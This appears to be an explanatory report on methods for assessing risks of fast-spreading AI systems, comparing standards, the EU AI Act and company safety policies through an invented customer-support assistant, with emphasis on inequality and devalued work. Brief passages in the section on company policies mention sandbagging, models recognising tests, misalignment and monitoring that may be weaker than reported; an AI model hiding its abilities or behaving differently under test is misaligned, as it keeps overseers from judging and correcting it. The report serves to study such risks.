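# Assessing the risks of AI systems that spread fast: methods, and the harms they must capture

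## What a risk assessment does, and why fast-spreading AI strains it

A risk assessment is a structured way of working out what can go wrong with a product, plant or policy, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. People use it to decide whether to release, change or withdraw the thing assessed. Many of the methods come from industries such as nuclear power and commercial aviation, where a plant or an aircraft takes years to build and an accident is hard to miss. AI developers and regulators have borrowed these methods, but they don't fit AI well. An AI system can reach millions of people before anyone finishes reviewing it. Some of its effects, such as wider inequality or a fall in the value of a person's work, also build up gradually and hurt some people much more than others.

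Risk assessment is one part of risk management, though Khlaaf (2023) complains that people often confuse the two. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she describes management as the continuous process by which an organisation identifies and handles all its risks, and assessment as a systematic method for finding, evaluating and reporting the risks of a particular system.

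### Three questions and a sum

The classical account comes from two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for any one scenario form a triplet: the scenario *s*, its probability *p*, and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole list of them:

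R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Most people encounter a shorter version, in which the analyst multiplies each scenario's probability by its damage and adds up the results. This sum, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_Nx_N, is the expected harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, expresses it in euros per year.

Suppose a warehouse faces two dangers. A small fire has a 10% chance of happening in any year and would cost $50,000. A roof collapse has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $5 million. Each adds $5,000 to the expected annual harm, for a total of $10,000, which the owner can compare with the price of sprinklers or new beams.

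But the owner could probably pay for the fire out of savings, while the roof might put the company out of business. Kaplan and Garrick therefore call "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". They keep the list of scenarios and plot it as a curve showing the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Their fuller definition replaces each probability with a frequency (how often the scenario would occur over very many repetitions) and a distribution showing how confident the analyst is in each possible value of that frequency.

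Critics of a famous reactor study objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. One reply was to add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. That evidence is tolerably good for a fleet of reactors with decades of operation, but very weak for a product three weeks old.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The United Nations' disaster-risk office, UNISDR, treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability in its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, explains the three with an earthquake. The hazard is the earthquake, with its probability and magnitude. Exposure covers the people and buildings in the zone. Vulnerability depends on how well the buildings stand up, and on whether the town has a response plan and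 temporary shelters.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses risk as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. Separating the factors helps show where to intervene. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by going slower (hazard), taking safer roads (exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (vulnerability). An extended version divides this product by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it.

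This framework needs some adjustment for AI, because the current UN definition of exposure, UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), covers people, housing and other "tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas", and a chatbot's hazards aren't tied to a place. For AI systems, a hazard is a feature of a system or its use that could cause harm. Exposure is how many people or institutions the hazard reaches, and how often. Vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them, and how poorly they could recover. Any one of the three can make a system risky. Zanotti and colleagues class AI that manages road traffic as high-hazard, since a failure can kill. Care robots for elderly people can be risky because their users are vulnerable. The recommender systems on very large platforms may combine low hazard and low vulnerability with enormous exposure.

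### Five stages, and two meanings of risk

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline, better known as ISO 31000, sets out the usual sequence of work, which neither breakdown provides. The assessor first sets the scope, context and criteria: which system is being assessed, who has it, and how much risk is too much. The next three stages are identification, where the assessor looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to; analysis, where the assessor estimates likelihood and consequences; and evaluation, where the assessor compares those estimates with the criteria. The last stage, treatment, is whatever the organisation then does about the risk. ISO uses "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout all five stages.

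A risk assessment depends heavily on its opening stage. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite a US aviation criterion that failures that would prevent continued safe flight must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Anyone can check an estimate against this threshold. They point out that with general-purpose AI, it can be unclear even who the affected parties are, and a group the assessor leaves out of the scope is unlikely to appear later in the analysis.

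Standards also define "risk" differently. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive or negative. In practice the objectives are usually those of the organisation doing the assessment. The main alternative definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which is for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

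For people outside the company, the Guide 51 definition seems better suited to physical injuries. It counts a customer's burnt hand as a harm in itself, whereas ISO 31000 counts it only through its effect on the company's objectives. But Guide 51 seems to leave out lost pay, which is not an injury to health or, on an ordinary reading, damage to property. ISO 31000 could include lost pay, because an organisation may choose any objectives, but few companies list the earnings of other companies' staff among theirs. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), AI risk frameworks have so far mostly taken this internal view, protecting providers and adopters and largely overlooking the people harmed.

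### An invented customer-support assistant

In an invented example, a company sells an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in place of a human support worker. The assistant handles 1 million conversations a month at launch and 400 million a month one year later. One conversation in 100,000 does material harm, for example because the assistant tells a customer that a recalled battery is safe to charge. The number of customers harmed each month therefore rises from 10 at launch to 4,000 a year later. Meanwhile, 400,000 support workers each lose $10,000 a year in pay, a total of $4 billion a year.

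Speed is the most obvious strain. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, which researchers measure by users, firms or volume of use over time, and for AI it has been very fast. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to an interview with an OpenAI product head reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An assessor's exposure figure therefore goes out of date during the assessment. If the invented assistant grows at a steady monthly rate, its volume rises about four and a half times during a three-month review. A worse problem is that evidence about the risks arrives as the technology spreads, although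 the assessment was supposed to come first. Zanotti and colleagues note that one can easily foresee people using a code-writing model to produce malware, but not how to put a probability on it before large-scale deployment. Until the evidence arrives, the assessor may face deep uncertainty, which means that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood or severity of the outcomes.

Scale would be a problem even if the assistant had taken twenty years to grow. A support manager can telephone every harmed customer when there are 10 a month, but calling 4,000 a month takes a whole department. The usual likelihood ratings barely change, because the rate per conversation is 1 in 100,000 in both cases and at least one harmful conversation a month is close to certain in both. An assessor who records only a likelihood category may well give the same rating twice, although 400 times as many people are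 harmed. The 4,000 cases could also all come from one mistake, repeated on the same sort of customer. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, but Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, and the same cause goes on producing them until someone changes the design. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how this applies to discrimination, where downstream products inherit a model's bias and may amplify it, until the harm is no longer a collection of isolated incidents. Harm on that scale can become a systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or an institution, breaks down or suffers damage beyond the sum of individual losses.

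A total or an average can hide distributional harm, which lies in who gains and who loses. Suppose one household on a street of ten gains $19,000 and the other nine lose $1,000 each. The average household is $1,000 better off, but nine out of ten are worse off. Similarly, if the support workers' $4 billion reappeared in full as savings for employers and lower prices for customers, the expected-harm sum would be zero. An analyst can partly correct for this with an equity weight, which makes a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person count for more, but ordinary assessments seldom include one. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, blame the triplet itself. They argue that the public cares about how consequences are distributed and about having a say, while the formal method includes too few of the factors that matter for reducing risk fairly. This criticism seems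 a little harsh, since Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, and an analyst could give workers' pay its own column. But the analyst would have to think of adding it, and Troxell and colleagues are right that choosing which consequences matter comes before estimating any probability and can't be settled by one.

Harms that involve no distinct event are the hardest to record. A support worker may keep her job but find that her skill at untangling a bad bill, which used to earn her raises and respect, now counts for little because an AI assistant does a passable job for pennies. This is a loss of individual value, a fall in what a person's work, skill or contribution is worth to others in pay, recognition or bargaining power. An analyst can draw the risk pathway, the step-by-step causal chain from a feature of an AI system to a harm in the world. The assistant answers the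 routine questions, employers need fewer people for them, more workers compete for the remaining jobs, and pay drifts down. But no step on that pathway would prompt an incident report, because this is diffuse harm, made of many small effects that would not count as incidents by themselves. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) similarly concludes that reporting thresholds accommodate casualties and property damage more readily than harms that are diffuse or cumulative, or that fall mostly on marginalised groups. Shifting baselines make the problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers compare each new model only with the previous one or with a competitor's, total risk can climb without anyone noticing.

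Experts take such harms seriously when an assessment includes them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds. The panel used a severity scale that assigns different kinds of harm to shared levels. A harm is "catastrophic" if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11%, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. The researchers caution that such figures are averaged beliefs, not measured frequencies. The panel also judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them.

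### What an ordinary assessment would record

Suppose a competent assessor reviews the invented assistant just before launch.

| Invented fact | Under Guide 51 | Under ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million conversations a month at launch | Recorded, as exposure | Recorded |
| 1 conversation in 100,000 does material harm | Recorded, where the harm is to health, property or the environment | Recorded, as refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation |
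| 400 million conversations a month a year later | Missing, unless the assessor forecasts growth or reopens the file | Perhaps present, as a sales target |
| 400,000 workers each lose $10,000 a year | Missing | Missing, unless the company makes those workers' pay one of its objectives |

The entries that the assessor is sure to fill in yield 10 harmed customers a month, and a sensible reviewer might well approve the release on that basis. The assessment omits the workers' loss of $4 billion a year, even though that loss is large. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used rates financial losses between $100 million and $10 billion as "severe", one level below catastrophic. A real vendor would have a further excuse for leaving the entry blank, since several competing products would be pushing down the same wages and nobody could show that any one of them accounted for the whole fall.

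## Choosing a framework: what standards, laws and company policies make assessors look at

The assessor of the invented assistant worked from two general definitions of risk. Most companies would start from something more specific to AI, such as a voluntary framework, a law or the developer's own policy. The choice largely determines what the assessor examines, whose losses count and when the work begins. Two competent people using different frameworks could assess the same assistant, and only one might have reason to ask about support workers' pay.

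### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibilities and set policies), map (describe the system, its setting and its likely effects), measure, and manage. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the framework, an organisation specifies why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting will matter, then maps the effects on individuals, communities and society.

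Examples of harm in NIST's framework include lost economic opportunity, discrimination against a group and damage to the global financial system. An assessor could therefore record a fall in wages as lost economic opportunity. But the framework doesn't require the company to act on that entry. Kaminski, a law professor, points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that NIST disclaims any role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A vendor could follow the framework, record that its assistant will cost support workers $4 billion a year, call the loss tolerable and release the assistant anyway.

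ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its focus on the organisation's own objectives. According to Ziosi and colleagues, its list of stakeholders runs from customers and suppliers to civil society organisations, affected communities and society at large. However, an assessor who consults all of them is still looking for risks to the organisation's objectives. If a support workers' union explained how pay would fall, for example, the assessor might record this as a risk of bad publicity for the company.

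Under ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 guide to impact assessment, the assessor considers how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and societies, and records benefits as well as harms. Lost pay fits here as an effect on a group, but it may go unrecorded because the company decides the scope of the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that impact-assessment tools often define dimensions such as well-being and fairness so loosely that assessors don't know which to apply or how.

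IEEE 7010-2020, a standard from an international engineers' association, requires assessors to identify groups that a system affects indirectly as well as directly. For self-driving cars, its list includes pedestrians, urban planners, parking enforcers and taxicab unions. A concrete example like this may help assessors more than a general instruction, because anyone working through the list would at least have to think about taxi drivers' livelihoods.

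### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is compulsory, but its most detailed duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are in this class because they are regulated products, such as machinery, or safety components of such products. Others are in it because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes some uses in employment, education, credit and law enforcement.

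Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the system's intended use and from misuse it could reasonably foresee. After release, it must add what it learns from monitoring the system.

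Article 27 covers certain deployers, the organisations that use a system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups this use is likely to affect, what specific harms they could suffer, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur. If part of the assessment goes out of date, the deployer must update it. A bank would have to think separately about recent immigrants with short credit histories, for example, because an average error rate could easily hide how often the system is wrong about them.

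The employment entry on the high-risk list covers AI that helps employers choose whom to hire, promote or dismiss, or that allocates and monitors employees' work. It applies to a program that ranks applicants for a support job, but not to one that makes the job unnecessary.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 27 concerns only Annex III systems, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

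The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the law more burdensome than expected. National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause in European AI regulation. But a product that spreads quickly can grow a lot in 16 months. If a high-risk product had launched on the old deadline and grown like the invented assistant, it would have reached 400 million conversations a month about four months before anyone had to comply with Article 9.

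### What companies write for themselves

Several large AI developers have also written frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test their most capable models and when they will add safeguards. Under these policies, the assessor examines a model, the trained system on which many products may run. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must act. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon.

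Ziosi and colleagues find that these policies concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on tendencies such as sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Companies give less systematic attention to the settings in which people use the models. They also use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or severe a harm is. In the UK nuclear industry, by contrast, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A regulator can't compare a model's ability to write malware with limits like these, because the damage also depends on who has the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

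Gradual economic harm is unlikely to meet the usual criteria. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prioritized risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hypothetical support workers lose $4 billion a year, gradually, and a government could in principle compensate them.

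The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of a long company assessment. It covers catastrophic risks from the automation of AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument on misalignment consists of numbered claims, such as that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mass displacement of workers is outside the report's scope.

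Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

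That review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had far more access when it studied the automation of research, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning.

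These reviews are still useful. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The October review suggests that a company assessment can make a good case that today's models are too weak to cause a particular catastrophe, but that this case stops holding as the models improve. Full access to a developer's files would also reveal little about support workers' pay, because most of the evidence is in other companies' payroll records.

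### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Unit assessed | Whose harm counts | What triggers it | When to redo it | Inequality, employment and devalued work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An AI system in its setting | People, groups, society, organisations and wider systems | The organisation's own choice | At intervals the organisation chooses | Lost economic opportunity and discrimination are in scope, with no duty to act |
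| ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation's work with AI | Anyone, so far as the harm affects the organisation's objectives | The organisation's own choice | Continuing review | Only through an objective |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system and its foreseeable uses | Individuals, groups and societies | Criteria the organisation sets | When the system or its use changes | Can enter as effects on groups or society |
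| AI Act, Article 9 | One high-risk system | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | High-risk classification | Regularly, throughout the system's life | Discrimination is in scope; a general fall in pay is not |
| AI Act, Article 27 | One deployer's use of a high-risk system | People and groups that this use is likely to affect | First use by a deployer the article covers | When any part goes out of date | Unequal treatment is in scope; pay only where a right is at stake |
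| Company safety policies | A developer's most capable models | Victims of catastrophic or very severe harm | Capability thresholds or a reporting schedule | With new models or reports; Anthropic's 2026 reports came in February and August | Generally outside the main risk categories |

Inequality most easily enters an assessment as discrimination, where a system treats two groups differently. Whether employment is included depends on how the assessor reads broad phrases such as "economic opportunity". None of the six frameworks lists the loss of individual value separately, so an assessor would have to think of it unprompted.

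### When a system has no single intended use

Standards bodies wrote most of the AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models were common. Ziosi and colleagues trace many of the present difficulties to this history. An assessor normally begins with the intended use, which is easy enough for software that looks for tumours in mammograms, because it has one task and a known group of users in a hospital. One person may use a general-purpose model to write legal letters while a lonely teenager uses it for comfort, and its developer may not know about either use.

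NIST partly addresses this by publishing separate profiles for particular sectors or uses. Assessors are also supposed to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for this immature. A model's capabilities depend on the wording of a request, the tools it can access and the other software around it. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations don't systematically list ways people might misuse their systems.

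Reuse also makes it harder to decide what an assessment should cover. ISO's standards distinguish producers, providers and customers of AI, but one company may be both producer and provider, and a customer that retrains a model for its own purposes begins to resemble a producer. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list everything a combined system depends on, or to say who is responsible where its parts connect.

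Suppose the invented assistant runs on another company's model. The developer checks whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The vendor checks the assistant's answers to billing questions, and a retailer that buys the assistant checks whether complaints go up. Even if all three do their jobs well, none of them will have considered support workers at other firms.

Legal categories let a company see quickly which duties apply, but a general-purpose system can fit several categories or none. Ziosi and colleagues warn that poor definitions can lead assessors to place a system in a low-risk category by mistake, and that companies have a reason to exploit them. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, while many of the serious harms appear only after other companies build it into their products.

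Listing more unintended uses would reveal some of these harms, but not the fall in support workers' pay, because support work is the assistant's intended use.

### Harms from a system that works

*ASTRA*, a framework from India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), deliberately excludes this kind of harm. It classifies AI risks in public services, starting with education and lending. It defines an AI safety risk as a hazard from a design flaw that makes a system depart from its intended function. The practical test is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate the risk.

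Bias in a lending model passes the test because the developer could retrain the model on more representative data. A user's malicious deepfake also passes, because the developer could have built better safeguards. Aggarwal and colleagues say that technical changes alone can't solve problems such as labour market disruption, digital addiction and cognitive atrophy, so these fail the test. They exclude all such problems from their scope, even though they consider them among the most serious risks that AI poses.

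There is a decent case for this exclusion. A lending team can act on a list of faults in its software, but it can do little about the national labour market. Stating the exclusion openly is also better than leaving readers to assume that someone has checked. *ASTRA* does cover some distributional effects. If a farming tool helps large farms while smallholders with poor internet connections fall behind, Aggarwal and colleagues count this as a risk because the tool has failed in its public purpose.

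It is not always clear whether a harm passes the test. If the invented assistant tells a customer that a recalled battery is safe, the vendor can correct the next version. The workers' lost pay is harder to classify. A more capable version would probably push pay down further, but the vendor could instead release one that drafts replies for human workers to check and send. If that preserved some jobs, the new version would have mitigated part of the harm, and labour disruption would pass the test.

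The real reason for the exclusion may be that the assistant does what its buyers want. Aggarwal and colleagues leave out the deliberate use of autonomous weapons on similar grounds, because such weapons work as designed. That is a reasonable way to define a product fault, but it doesn't justify leaving a harm out of an assessment.

The AI Act has a comparable limit. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The limit makes some sense, because a software vendor can't reasonably be expected to repair the labour market. But a provider can use this limit to leave lost pay out of its Article 9 file, and no other article requires the provider to record it elsewhere.

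### Does the word "risk" narrow the view?

Kaminski argues that some of this narrowing happens as soon as lawmakers decide to treat a harm as a risk. Risk analysis developed alongside insurance and statistics, and usually measures effects on whole populations. A large gain for the public can therefore outweigh even an immense injury to one person. Analysts have also often used the average adult white man as their standard person, which can hide harm to people who differ from him.

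Harms that are easy to measure also tend to take precedence. Kaminski cites the complaint that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk. Numbers can also obscure value judgments. When regulators used animal studies to set safe levels of substances in food, they applied a factor of 100 to allow for differences between animals and people. Kaminski describes this factor as a policy decision, though it looked scientific. The draft AI Act called for testing against "probabilistic thresholds", and she asks how anyone could set one for harm to dignity or autonomy.

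Kaminski's third objection is that risk regulation usually assumes people will use the technology, and so tries to fix it. In the United States, some doctors and pharmacists see software scores that are supposed to indicate a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Critics worry that the scores may disadvantage women, who are more likely to have records of trauma from abuse. Kaminski notes that few people seriously propose abandoning such monitoring, although it might not work. Risk rules also seldom compensate the people they fail to protect.

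The hypothetical support workers show that these objections can apply separately. Their lost pay is easy to express in dollars but disappears in the total. The loss of respect for a skill that took a worker ten years to learn may never be given a number.

Kaminski also sets out the case for risk regulation, parts of which she has made herself. If injured people had to rely on suing instead, a worker whose raise never came would have to show which of several competing assistants was to blame, and the lawsuit could easily cost more than the raise. Some harms take years to appear, and others are too small for any one person to pursue. A regulator can change a system's design before it hurts anyone, and can deal with many small losses together.

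Regulators can also use risk to set priorities. In what Kaminski calls the "UK version", they direct their staff and enforcement towards the activities that pose the greatest risks. An agency with 20 inspectors for 5,000 AI products has to rank the products, and expected damage seems a better basis for that than press coverage.

The defence is strongest for diffuse harm, which lawsuits would probably handle worst. It is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't help an assessor choose which harms to include. Kaminski herself sees good reasons for at least some risk regulation of AI. An assessor could answer part of her criticism by reporting results for separate groups and describing in writing any harms that haven't been quantified. The assumption that the product will go ahead is harder to correct, because companies rarely commission assessments of products they are willing to abandon.

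### The invented assistant under two frameworks

If the vendor follows the NIST framework before launch, its assessor first maps the system's purpose, users and setting, then estimates its effects based on expected use, experience with similar systems, incident reports and comments from outsiders. The file would again show 10 harmed customers a month at launch. It would also include the growth forecast if someone from the sales department took part in the assessment.

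The assessment could also cover the support workers, since economic opportunity is in scope. But they don't work for the vendor or use its product, and incident reports would rarely mention them. For measurement, the vendor already has millions of test conversations in which to count wrong answers, but no data on wages. It would probably improve its list of recalled products, release the assistant and review it a year later. With steady monthly growth, the assistant would harm about 6,000 customers before that review. The assessor could have prevented much of this harm by tying the review to the number of conversations, which NIST's framework allows but doesn't require.

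Under the AI Act, the vendor must first determine whether the assistant is high-risk. Answering questions about bills and batteries isn't an Annex III use. The assistant isn't a safety component either, because under the amending regulation, systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation have no safety function. The vendor must make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to carry out an Article 9 process, and the retailers that buy the assistant don't have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. Neither article therefore requires anyone to record the bad battery advice, the growth or the lost pay.

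If a public welfare office instead used the same assistant to decide who qualifies for benefits, both articles would apply from December 2027, because that is an Annex III use. The office would have to consider claimants who might wrongly lose their income, and perhaps treat those with poor literacy as a separate group. The assessment might also cover the office's own telephone staff, for instance if their dismissal raised a question under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects workers against unjustified dismissal. It would still leave out support workers at other employers, because the Charter does not protect them against a fall in market wages.

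## Listing the harms, including inequality and the loss of individual value

Both assessments omitted support workers at other employers because nobody was required to list them. Before estimating anything, an assessor lists the harms a system might cause, and all later work starts from this list. Analysts give each entry a probability and a severity, engineers design safeguards against the worst ones, and staff watch for the listed harms after release. A harm missing from the list adds nothing to the expected-harm sum, just as if someone had shown it to be impossible.

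A wrong estimate is much easier to correct than an omission from the list of harms. If the vendor of the invented assistant expects 1 harmful conversation in a million and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, complaints will soon reveal the mistake because someone is counting them, but nobody counts a harm that isn't listed. Some evidence can also be collected only before release. If a union asks a year after launch whether customers and managers respect support workers less than they used to, the assessor can add that harm to the list but can't go back and survey people's attitudes before the assistant arrived.

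### Where the entries come from

Assessors can find harms to list in records of past incidents, in published lists, and by asking people the system may affect. Incident records are concrete, but they tend to capture sudden harms more than gradual ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a classification that researchers built from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Such a collection could easily include a chatbot insulting a customer but would probably miss a gradual fall in pay.

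For *Particip-AI* (2024), researchers asked lay people to imagine future uses of AI and rate their benefits and harms. Excluding a miscellaneous category, uses aimed at society, such as new ways to tackle homelessness, had the highest average ratings for both benefit (6.57) and harm (6.51). Uses in personal life averaged 5.12 for benefit and 4.43 for harm. An assessor who asks people only how a product would affect their own lives may therefore hear about fewer serious harms.

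Who writes the list also matters. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening job applicants and worries mainly about its reputation. The company might put "biased recommendations" on its list, then remove the entry if the press never reported the bias.

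A published list of harms gives the assessor a starting point, but it won't be complete. The UN's AI advisory body called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024).

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most useful starting point is probably the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they compiled it in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they began searching for documents that classify AI risks, and found 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising records first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 experts had recommended another 122, of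 which 31 qualified.

The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where they could. They then tried to fit these risks into an existing classification of risks from language models, changing the categories wherever something didn't fit. After several rounds they had seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. They could place 87% of the risks. Most of the others were too vague or weren't really risks.

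The average source covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. An assessor who uses one published framework as a checklist can therefore expect to miss about two thirds of the subdomains.

Socioeconomic harms are fairly well represented. Slattery and colleagues found that 44% of the sources mentioned increased inequality or worse jobs, 41% centralization of power, 38% environmental harm, and 32% the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Governance failure appeared in 27%, and competitive dynamics, where developers race each other and release unsafe systems, in 21%. For comparison, 63% mentioned unfair discrimination.

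These percentages show how often documents mention each risk, which is only weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity, although Saeri and colleagues later had their expert panel rate its 24 subdomains. The percentages also depend on the selection rules. The team excluded documents about a single type of risk and documents that discuss AI's effects without naming specific risks, so a labour economist's paper on falling wages would probably not qualify. The 32% therefore shows how often general lists of AI risks mention devalued work, and researchers may know much more about it than the figure suggests.

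The sorting has weaknesses too. One reviewer usually classified each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. Each risk went into a single subdomain, so a source that describes biased hiring as a cause of unequal pay may count under bias or inequality, but not both.

Slattery and colleagues also classified the risks by cause, attributing 42% to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans. Considering both causes is useful when assessing the invented assistant, because support workers lose pay through their employers' decisions, and an assessor who looked only for mistakes by the AI would miss that loss.

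### Four kinds of unequal harm

People use words like "bias" and "inequality" for several different problems. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), for example, defines macro socio-economic harms as unfair imbalances in socioeconomic relations across society, which could include almost any of these problems. An assessor's list of harms needs narrower entries, because each problem requires different evidence.

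| Harm | Example | Possible indicator | Sources in the repository that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system works worse for some groups | A model trained on a few languages misunderstands people who write in others | Error rate for each group | 16% |
| Unfair decisions about individuals | A lender's model rejects a creditworthy applicant because of her ethnicity | Approval rates for applicants with matching finances | 63% |
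| A wider gap in income or wealth | Support workers' pay falls and the savings go to shareholders | Income of a household near the top compared with one near the bottom | 44% |
| Concentration of power | Most retailers depend on one AI supplier, which can raise its prices or cut them off | The largest supplier's market share, and the time a customer needs to switch | 41% |

The repository's categories don't match these four exactly. For instance, its inequality heading also covers worse jobs, and its power heading covers the unfair distribution of benefits.

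An average can hide unequal performance. Suppose that one in ten of the invented assistant's conversations is with a customer writing in a second language, and that the harm rate is 5.5 per 100,000 in those conversations and 0.5 per 100,000 in the rest. The overall rate is still 1 per 100,000, but customers writing in a second language face 11 times the risk and suffer more than half the harm.

Any of these problems can occur without the others. Dictation software that struggles with Glaswegian accents doesn't make a decision about anyone. A hiring program may read every CV equally well and still treat people unfairly, because the employer has told it to reject anyone with a gap in employment, which many mothers have. An assistant that served every customer perfectly could still widen the income gap. Power doesn't always follow money, either. A supplier with thin profits might be able to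 shut down half the online shops in a country the week before Christmas. (Ordinary people can also lose political influence, if governments come to depend less on their work.)

Fixing one problem may worsen another. If the vendor improves the assistant's Polish, Polish-speaking customers get better answers, but Polish-speaking support workers become easier to replace.

### Lower pay for a skill

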